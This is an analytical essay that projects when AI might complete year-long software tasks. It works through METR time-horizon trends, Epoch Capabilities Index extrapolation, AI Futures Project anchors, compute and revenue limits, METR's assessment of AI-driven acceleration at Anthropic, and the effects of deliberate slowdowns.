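Uncertainty in the human task times affects the doubling time less than it affects the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

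METR published a new version in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

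### From sixteen hours to a year

If the doubling time stays constant, the projection needs only one formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target/current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon must double. Going from 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. Going from 16 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours) takes 7.0. The work-year is 28 months away at four months per doubling and 49 months away at seven. The following table uses April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, as the starting date.

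| Target | Success rate | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 50% | 3.4 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year of work | 50% | 7.0 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| One month of work | 80% | 5.8 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| One year of work | 80% | 9.3 | May 2029 | September 2031 |

Six of the eight dates fall between 2028 and 2030. The exceptions are May 2027, for the easiest target at the faster rate, and September 2031, for the hardest target at the slower one. But the table contains only two targets and two success rates, and the number of dates inside the range depends on which ones were chosen.

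The doubling time and the target affect the forecast date most. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, AI reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a work-year 21 months later. Changing the target from a work-month to a work-year adds 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 9 to 17 months.

The starting horizon matters less than its wide interval suggests, because the formula uses its logarithm. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, models reach a work-year horizon at 50% success in November 2028 at the faster rate and November 2030 at the slower one. If it was 55 hours, the dates are January 2028 and April 2029. A sixfold uncertainty in the starting horizon changes the date by 11 to 19 months. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shifts it by only five to eight months in either direction.

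A doubling time of seven months is based on a longer record, while four months is closer to recent growth. At METR's fastest January estimate, 89 days, the time horizon would reach a work-year at the end of 2027. But estimates from short periods are based on few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once one type of training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

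GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September, about a 40-hour work week, provides a rough check on the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in April, a four-month doubling time predicts 38 hours by September, and a seven-month doubling time predicts 26. The faster rate fits better, but the difference between 26 and 40 hours is small compared with the measurement errors, and the two models' figures come from different versions of the suite. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, the newer estimate, it reaches a work-year in about May 2028.

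The same method gave later dates in 2025, when Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a work-month at 50% success was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The table now puts that milestone between May 2027 and April 2028, because horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues had warned that their interval left out most of the uncertainty, which came from possible changes to the trend and from whether results on test tasks carry over to real work.

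### Which task length would count as AGI?

The projection gives a date when AI could complete tasks of a given length, but someone must decide what length corresponds to AGI. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees often become useful after about a month. They also cite Richard Ngo's idea of a "1-month AGI", which outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task. Ngo expected such a system to surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But his definition covers all kinds of work, while Kwa and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon only on software tasks.

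Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects to newspaper and online summaries that turned the 2025 result into "AGI in five years". It concludes that the study is little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for another essential skill is one-tenth as long and grows at the same rate, it reaches any target 3.3 doublings later, or 13 to 23 months.

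The target also depends on whose work was timed. METR's timings resemble those of a new employee or a contractor who doesn't know the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If that ratio also held for long projects, a year of an experienced employee's work would be 10,000 to 36,000 hours on METR's scale. This would add 9 to 29 months to the projection. But the ratio comes from a small set of repairs, and it might shrink on long projects because a newcomer has time to learn.

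A shorter target task length could also be enough, because managers routinely divide a year's work into pieces and check each one. An AI that reliably completes month-long pieces might do most of what a year-long project requires. This depends on how well AI can divide the project and notice when a piece has gone wrong, which a single task length doesn't measure.

Forecasters also have to choose what success rate to require. An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks that take people a year would be very useful for work that is easy to check, because people could discard the failures, but much less useful for running a company's payroll. Repeated attempts also help less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a second attempt can help only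 with that last group.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending Mythos Preview's fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Reaching one year of work from there takes almost 15 doublings, which would happen by March 2031 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by December 2034 if it doubles every seven. The four-minute figure is very uncertain, but requiring near-perfect reliability clearly pushes the date beyond 2030 unless growth accelerates.

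### Could the curve bend upwards?

A constant doubling time is itself an assumption. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes D months, then n doublings take

10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the 7.0 doublings needed to reach a work-year take 21 months instead of 28, which moves the date from August 2028 to January 2028. As the number of doublings grows, the total time approaches a limit of 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in August 2029 and passes every longer target, whether ten years or a thousand, before then. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches a work-year in June 2029.

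Curves of the first kind are called superexponential, and the timelines model behind *AI 2027* used one in a large share of its simulated runs. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique arguing that the forecasters had too little evidence for this curve. He objected that it reached an infinite horizon at a fixed time almost regardless of the starting value, so changing the present horizon from minutes to seconds would barely delay the result. He also found that the curve fitted METR's historical data poorly when he ran it backwards, and that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not come from the model they had used.

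Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but defended the upward bend. They argued that an AI that can do everything people can do has an infinite horizon, because no task is too long for it. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point before AGI. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Kwa and colleagues also accept that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon.

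If an AGI's time horizon really is infinite, the curve must eventually bend upward. That doesn't show that the bend comes by 2028, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Titotal's strongest objection is to those choices, because they guarantee that the model reaches an infinite horizon by a certain date, which largely assumes the conclusion. His demand that the curve fit past data is a weaker objection if the bend hasn't started yet.

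METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on its data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. A hyperbolic curve also reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would enormously change the predicted final level. Growth has been faster since 2024, which could mean either continuing acceleration or a single change from one steady rate to another. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 2.9 months in January and 3.6 months in November, which gives no sign of continued shortening. This is a weak test because the two estimates used different task suites.

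Earlier comparisons were misleading in both directions. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, while the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. He called this strong evidence against the model. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours the following April, so progress was behind the line but much closer to it than GPT-5's result had suggested.

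### Extrapolating the Epoch Capabilities Index

Besides task horizons, forecasters also extend the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The index estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can compare old and new models that never took the same test. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, cites Epoch's estimate of growth of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

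Growth may be faster inside some companies. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind the AI Futures Project's latest revisions, examined both Anthropic's public models and its unreleased ones. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR reached the estimate.

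The ECI trend gives no AGI date by itself, because nobody knows what score an AGI would have. At 14 points a year, the leading score rises by 28 points in two years, and at twice that rate it rises by 56, but neither figure measures how much work an AI can do. A forecaster can convert ECI points into task horizons. If the index rises 15 points in a year while the horizon doubles three times, each doubling corresponds to five points, and the seven doublings to a work-year need 35 points, or 28 months. This reproduces the August 2028 date because the conversion uses the same growth rates, so it is not a second piece of evidence.

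The conversion is more useful for estimating how a change of pace would affect the wait. If the index grew twice as fast and a doubling still corresponded to five points, the wait would fall from 28 months to 14.

### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project's models start from trends like these and add the effects of more computing power, more researchers and AI that speeds up AI research. They first forecast the Automated Coder (AC), a stage before AGI. Until the summer of 2026, the group used METR's 80% horizon to estimate how capable an AC must be. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in April, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

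At a constant four months per doubling, cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which moves the date about six months earlier. In the table above, an 80% horizon of one year arrives in May 2029, but Kokotajlo's April median for AC was mid-2028. His date is earlier than the one from METR's straight line because his model also allows doublings to become shorter and AI to accelerate research.

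By August, the group considered this anchor seriously weak. Its forecasters didn't know which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does, and they disagreed about how superexponential the trend would be. They added two alternatives.

They prefer to anchor on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version of the model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for AC. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in spring 2028.

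This target is easier to interpret, but its present value is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because engineers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a current uplift of 4 puts AC in autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 puts it in spring 2030. The forecasters suspect that employees exaggerate the benefit, although a constant exaggeration would distort the growth rate of uplift less than its level.

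The other new anchor is revenue. The group found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company with an AC would have. The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. They expect Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow soon, and the relationship between revenue and ECI might not remain exponential.

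Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three anchors gave similar dates for AC. This agreement deserves only modest weight, because he chose each anchor's uncertain inputs himself and ran them through one model with the same assumptions about computing power and research. The group tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but it admits unconscious bias is possible.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. All these dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible.

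### How errors grow with distance

Trend forecasts have been tested on other technologies. J. Doyne Farmer, one of the co-authors of the solar study, and François Lafond examined 53 of them in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves at a steady average rate with an unpredictable shock each year. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, a forecast τ years ahead that uses m years of data has a typical error of

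K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate, and it grows with the square of the distance because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off every year. More data reduce the second term but not the first. Farmer and Lafond found that their historical forecast errors matched a version of this model in which good and bad years tend to cluster, which makes the errors larger.

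We can apply the formula roughly to time horizons by assuming that K is one doubling a year, which is not pessimistic. The horizon doubled about 3.6 times in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but hardly changed between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4.

The four-month doubling time is based on data since the start of 2024. In April 2026, that was 2.3 years of data, and August 2028 was another 2.3 years away. The typical error for a forecast that far ahead is 2.2 doublings, or nearly nine months. With twenty years of data, it would be 1.6 doublings. With the same 2.3 years of data but a forecast five years ahead, it would be 4.0 doublings.

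For the faster projection, an interval of one typical error on either side runs from late 2027 to spring 2029 and should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time. The seven-month rate is based on about seven years of data, but its projected date is four years away. Its typical error is 2.5 seven-month doublings, which gives an interval from late 2028 to autumn 2031. Both intervals are for when AI can complete work-year-long tasks of the kind METR uses with 50% success. They don't account for doubt about whether that amounts to AGI, and they assume the average growth rate stays the same.

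## Will the trend continue, slow down or speed up?

The projections that AI will complete year-long software tasks between 2028 and 2030 depend on what causes AI to improve. A child may grow six centimetres a year from the age of five to ten, but nobody extends that line to the age of 30, because people know what makes children grow and when it stops. AI has improved because companies have trained it with more computing power (compute), found better algorithms and hired more researchers, all of which takes money, electricity, chips and data. In 2026 AI also became a significant cause of its own progress, because it now does part of the research.

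### How long can the inputs grow?

The next table shows how fast four inputs have been growing and how far they would get in four more years. The figures for compute, algorithms and staff appear in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The figure for revenue growth comes from Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and excludes Google's Gemini.

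| Input | Recent growth per year | Growth by the end of 2030 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | 256 to 625 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | About 3.5 times | About 150 times |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6 times | 6.6 times |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 8 times (2026, annualised) | About 4,100 times |

Revenue can't keep growing at this rate. If the companies' combined annual revenue is $100 billion at the end of 2026, growing eightfold a year would take it to $51 trillion by the end of 2029, nearly half of the world's current annual output. Even at 3.2 times a year, the rate in 2024, it would exceed $10 trillion by the end of 2030. Todd also shows that the overall growth rate can rise without any company speeding up. OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases.

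Companies can spend ahead of revenue by borrowing or selling shares. In November AP reported that Anthropic was planning what could be the largest stock offering ever. But if a training run costs $1 billion in 2026, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar each year, spending would have to grow 3.2-fold a year, and a training run in 2030 would cost more than $100 billion. Investors would fund that only if revenue had also grown enormously.

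The same arithmetic applies to electricity. If the largest run draws 200 megawatts in 2026 and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the largest run in 2030 will need about 21 gigawatts, the output of some twenty large nuclear reactors. Training for longer reduces the power needed, and companies can spread the work over several sites. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI judged that compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. A year later, their colleagues Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho expected growth to slow because larger projects take longer to build, so companies must commit money further in advance.

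Chipmakers can increase supply for a while by using a larger share of their existing factories for AI chips, but after that they need new factories, which take years to build. It is harder to tell whether a shortage of data will slow progress. The supply of human writing is finite, but companies increasingly train models on problems that a computer can set and check. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that data would hold back progress in the next twelve months.

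Hiring could continue at its present pace until 2030. A company with 5,000 staff would grow to 33,000, which is not unusual for a technology company, although the later recruits might be less skilled. Algorithms are the least certain input. The 95% interval around Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress runs from about 2 to 37 times a year. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute, so a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

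Most of these inputs could therefore keep growing at close to their present rates through 2028. For that growth to continue to 2030, AI would have to become one of the largest industries in the world, and growth at these rates far beyond 2030 is close to impossible unless AI transforms the economy first. OpenAI's spending forecasts, reported in 2025, showed its compute growth slowing from about 2028.

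### AGI by about 2030, or much later

Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, and others conclude from these limits that AGI will arrive by about 2030 or may take much longer. In their view, the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because rapid growth lets developers test AI at new scales each year. Once money, electricity and chips run short, scale will grow more slowly and the yearly chance will fall.

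We can test the argument by assuming that each doubling of compute has the same chance of producing AGI. In the next table, compute doubles twice a year from 2027 to 2030, then once every two years.

| Chance of AGI per doubling | Yearly hazard, 2027–2030 | Yearly hazard from 2031 | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 5.1% | 57% | 85% | Spring 2030 |
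| 7% | 14% | 3.6% | 44% | 73% | Early 2034 |
| 4% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 28% | 52% | End of 2048 |

The hazard falls by almost three-quarters in 2031, which would explain how a forecast can have both an early median and a long tail. The table also shows why medians are so far apart. Giving each doubling a 10% chance of producing AGI rather than 4% is a difference of a factor of 2.5, but it moves the median by more than 18 years, because at 4% it takes more doublings to reach the median and the later ones come in the slow years.

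The argument supports a distribution with much of its probability before 2031 and a long tail. It doesn't by itself support a median between 2028 and 2030, because the table doesn't show which row is right. It also assumes that the hazard depends on doublings of compute. In 2031 researchers would have 256 times as much compute as at the start of 2027, and they could run far more experiments each year. If AGI mainly needs a few new ideas, and finding them depends on how many experiments researchers run, the hazard might stay high long after growth in compute slows.

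### What slower compute growth does to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how closely METR's time horizons depend on compute. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and each doubling of that product lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and new improvements become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the result is

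growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

All growth rates here are in doublings per year. The number γ is how many times the horizon doubles when compute doubles and algorithms stay the same. The ratio λ/β is how much faster algorithms improve when experiment compute grows faster, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

To estimate γ, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ in compute but share the same algorithms. They found a γ of about 0.45, and they quote a λ/β of about 0.95 from related work. Multiplying γ by 1 + λ/β gives 0.45 × 1.95, so the horizon doubles about 0.88 times for each doubling of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice and the horizon doubles about 1.8 times, or once every 6.8 months. That is close to METR's long-run figure of about seven months,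 though neither γ nor λ/β comes from METR's trend.

In the model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. If human researchers are counted as another input, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend implies. At 80% success, AI would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend implies.

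Those dates already look too late. Their main forecast predicted a two-year delay in reaching the one-week horizon, which puts it in late 2027 at the earliest, but GPT-6 Astra reached about a work-week in September 2026. A variant in which extra compute becomes less useful predicted a seven-year delay. But the modelled slowdown doesn't start until around 2028, so the early result is stronger evidence against their seven-month starting trend than against the link between compute and horizons.

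The next table applies their rule to the projections that start from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon in April 2026, assuming that compute growth halves at the start of 2029 and that horizon growth halves at the same time.

| Milestone | Doubling time before 2029 | No slowdown | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of work, 50% success | 4 months | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| One year of work, 80% success | 4 months | May 2029 | October 2029 |
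| One year of work, 50% success | 7 months | May 2030 | August 2031 |
| One year of work, 80% success | 7 months | September 2031 | June 2034 |

The slowdown adds no delay on the fastest path and almost three years on the slowest. A small disagreement about the present growth rate can therefore lead to a large disagreement about dates, as in the hazard table.

Progress might also slow before the growth in compute does. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration since 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with much more reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the compute it uses, and that companies could expand it quickly only because they started from so little. Making it ten times larger adds 9% to the compute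 for a training run if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the whole run 5.5 times larger if it starts at half. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts is based on the same reasoning.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence against an early slowdown is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code volumes and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

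METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, using data that left out the newest models.

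The 1.9 figure depends on how METR analysed the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to AGI dates. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in 2023 and 2024, some of its later acceleration was Anthropic catching up with other companies, which doesn't bring the first AGI closer. METR mentions that it might be overstating the acceleration because the early growth rate was low. If Anthropic's true earlier rate was 25% higher than measured, the 1.9 falls to 1.5.

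METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI (tentatively 80%), but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees said AI helped mainly as an assistant and rarely completed research by itself. METR also found no limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within a year, but it isn't confident in this conclusion and changed its mind about these limits several times during the assessment.

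This seems to conflict with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which time horizons grow faster only if compute does. The two can still be reconciled, because the model also counts compute for experiments, and METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth there. A simpler explanation is that AI has made research labour much more productive, which their main model excludes by assumption.

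Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers such polls very weak evidence because people answer them with little effort. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

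A large gain in researchers' productivity produces a much smaller gain in overall progress. Suppose half of normal progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues quote an estimate that research output rises with labour to the power of 0.67 when compute for experiments stays fixed. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, algorithms then improve 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress is 1.3 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, researchers would have to be 3.7 times as productive. If they were 12 times as productive, progress would be about three times as fast, which is at the top of the range METR thinks plausible.

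Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic has no preference between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. Few people answering a quick poll are likely to have considered that choice. Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that its researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

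METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

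METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Its researchers also disagreed with each other about how to interpret the evidence. The redactions therefore aren't a reason to suspect METR of exaggerating, but they leave readers relying on a small team's judgement of data the team found ambiguous.

### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much AI alone was speeding up progress, so that they could turn METR's report into a 2027 forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive in the group.

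They then estimated a date for SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
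| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI research can accelerate without more compute | 2027 |
| Their own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group ran their model many times with different assumptions and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's finding. The remaining runs tended to assume that in September AI already had the research taste of an average researcher. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later, because the recent growth then had to be slower.

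Most methods give 2027, but they are not independent. Three extend trends in Anthropic's data or its employees' reports, and the filtered model assumes that METR's estimate is correct. Filtering also keeps only runs to which the model had assigned a low probability. If the model leaves out something important about AI research, so do the surviving runs. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their August model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

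A finding that was very unlikely under a model may also be partly mistaken. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to AI having sped up progress by at least 1.7 times. She thinks METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should raise her probability to 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096), or 20%. If the chance of a mistaken report were 2% instead of 10%, she should raise it to 56%. How much she should change her forecast therefore depends on how reliable the measurement is, which the redactions make hard to judge.

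METR's figure of 1.4 with other companies included would imply a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, so a result of 1.3 would be little surprise and would give much less reason to move a forecast by two years. Others were less surprised because they had expected a larger speed-up. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5.

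Forecasters also need to avoid counting the acceleration twice. The horizon doubling time of about four months comes from recent models, some of which Anthropic developed with substantial help from AI, so the trend already includes part of the speedup. Halving the doubling time because progress has doubled in speed would count that part again, and a steeper line is justified only if progress accelerates further.

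### Can AI research keep accelerating itself?

If better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI, progress could in principle keep accelerating without more compute. Whether it does depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. In a July note listed by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models when this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

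Whitfill and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and its contribution grows in proportion to the efficiency of algorithms. A 1% improvement in algorithms then raises labour by 1%. With compute fixed, this eventually produces a further improvement of

0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64%.

That improvement produces another 0.41%, then 0.26%, and so on. The gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 times the original improvement, so the boost is substantial but limited.

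Modest changes in the inputs give very different answers. If λ/β is 1.5 instead of 0.95, each improvement produces another of the same size and the series never ends. If research needs no extra compute for experiments, the original 0.95 gives a total of 20 times. Nobody has measured these quantities precisely enough to choose between these outcomes, and the quantities may change as AI takes over different parts of research.

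People who doubt that AI research can accelerate itself usually expect some other input to hold it back. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the key developments at 2045 or later. Besiroglu compared the idea of an intelligence explosion to describing the Industrial Revolution as a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities mattered too. By the same reasoning, the slowest necessary change limits how much smarter AI can speed up everything else.

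This objection is stronger for the economy than for AI research. An AI company can change how it works in weeks, while farms, courts and hospitals take years. METR's findings also count somewhat against the objection, since the pace at Anthropic apparently doubled without any obvious shortage stopping it. But SAR replaces only a research staff, so a forecaster who expects SAR in 2027 still needs a separate argument for how soon AI will match people at nearly all other cognitive work, including jobs that can't be learned from tasks with checkable answers.

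### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies and governments can also delay AGI on purpose. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. The data in METR's assessment ended less than seven weeks later, too soon to show whether the call had any effect.

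If only some companies pause, the delay to AI progress is shorter than the pause itself. For example, if the leading company is six months ahead and stops for a year, the second company catches up after six months, so AI reaches the next milestone only six months late. An industry-wide pause has a larger effect, but companies may keep buying chips and developing algorithms while training is paused, then make up some of the lost time afterwards.

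A long slowdown can delay progress more than a short pause. Suppose, starting again from Mythos Preview's horizon in April 2026, that the doubling time is four months until the end of 2026 and eight months after that. AI would then be able to do tasks that take a person a work-year, with 50% success, in March 2030. If the doubling time stayed at four months, it would reach that point in August 2028. The 19-month difference is longer than any training pause a company is likely to accept voluntarily.

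Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same article they urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If people heed their warning, SAR will probably arrive later than 2027, but that would not show that their conditional forecast was wrong.

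## Do benchmark trends measure progress towards AGI?

Forecasts of 2028 to 2030 could be wrong even if every trend continues. METR's time horizons and the ECI measure how well AI does on test tasks, which may be a poor sample of what skilled people do. If so, AI could pass a time horizon of one work-year in 2028 and still be unable to do most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the graph covers only software tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) had already called the link between test results and real-world impact unclear, because the models of the time couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

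### Why test tasks are tidier than jobs

A benchmark designer has to run each task many times on many models, and can't pay an expert to read every answer. This favours tasks that come with all the necessary files, a fixed goal and a result that a program can check, such as "Make this program run twice as fast without changing its output". "Find out why customers have stopped using this program" is unsuitable because the AI would have to question people and decide which complaints matter, and no program could score the answer. Both tasks might take a person a day, but only the first is likely to appear in a benchmark.

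The choice of tasks can make AI look more capable than it is. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work, and found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, which can pass code that is too badly organised to use.

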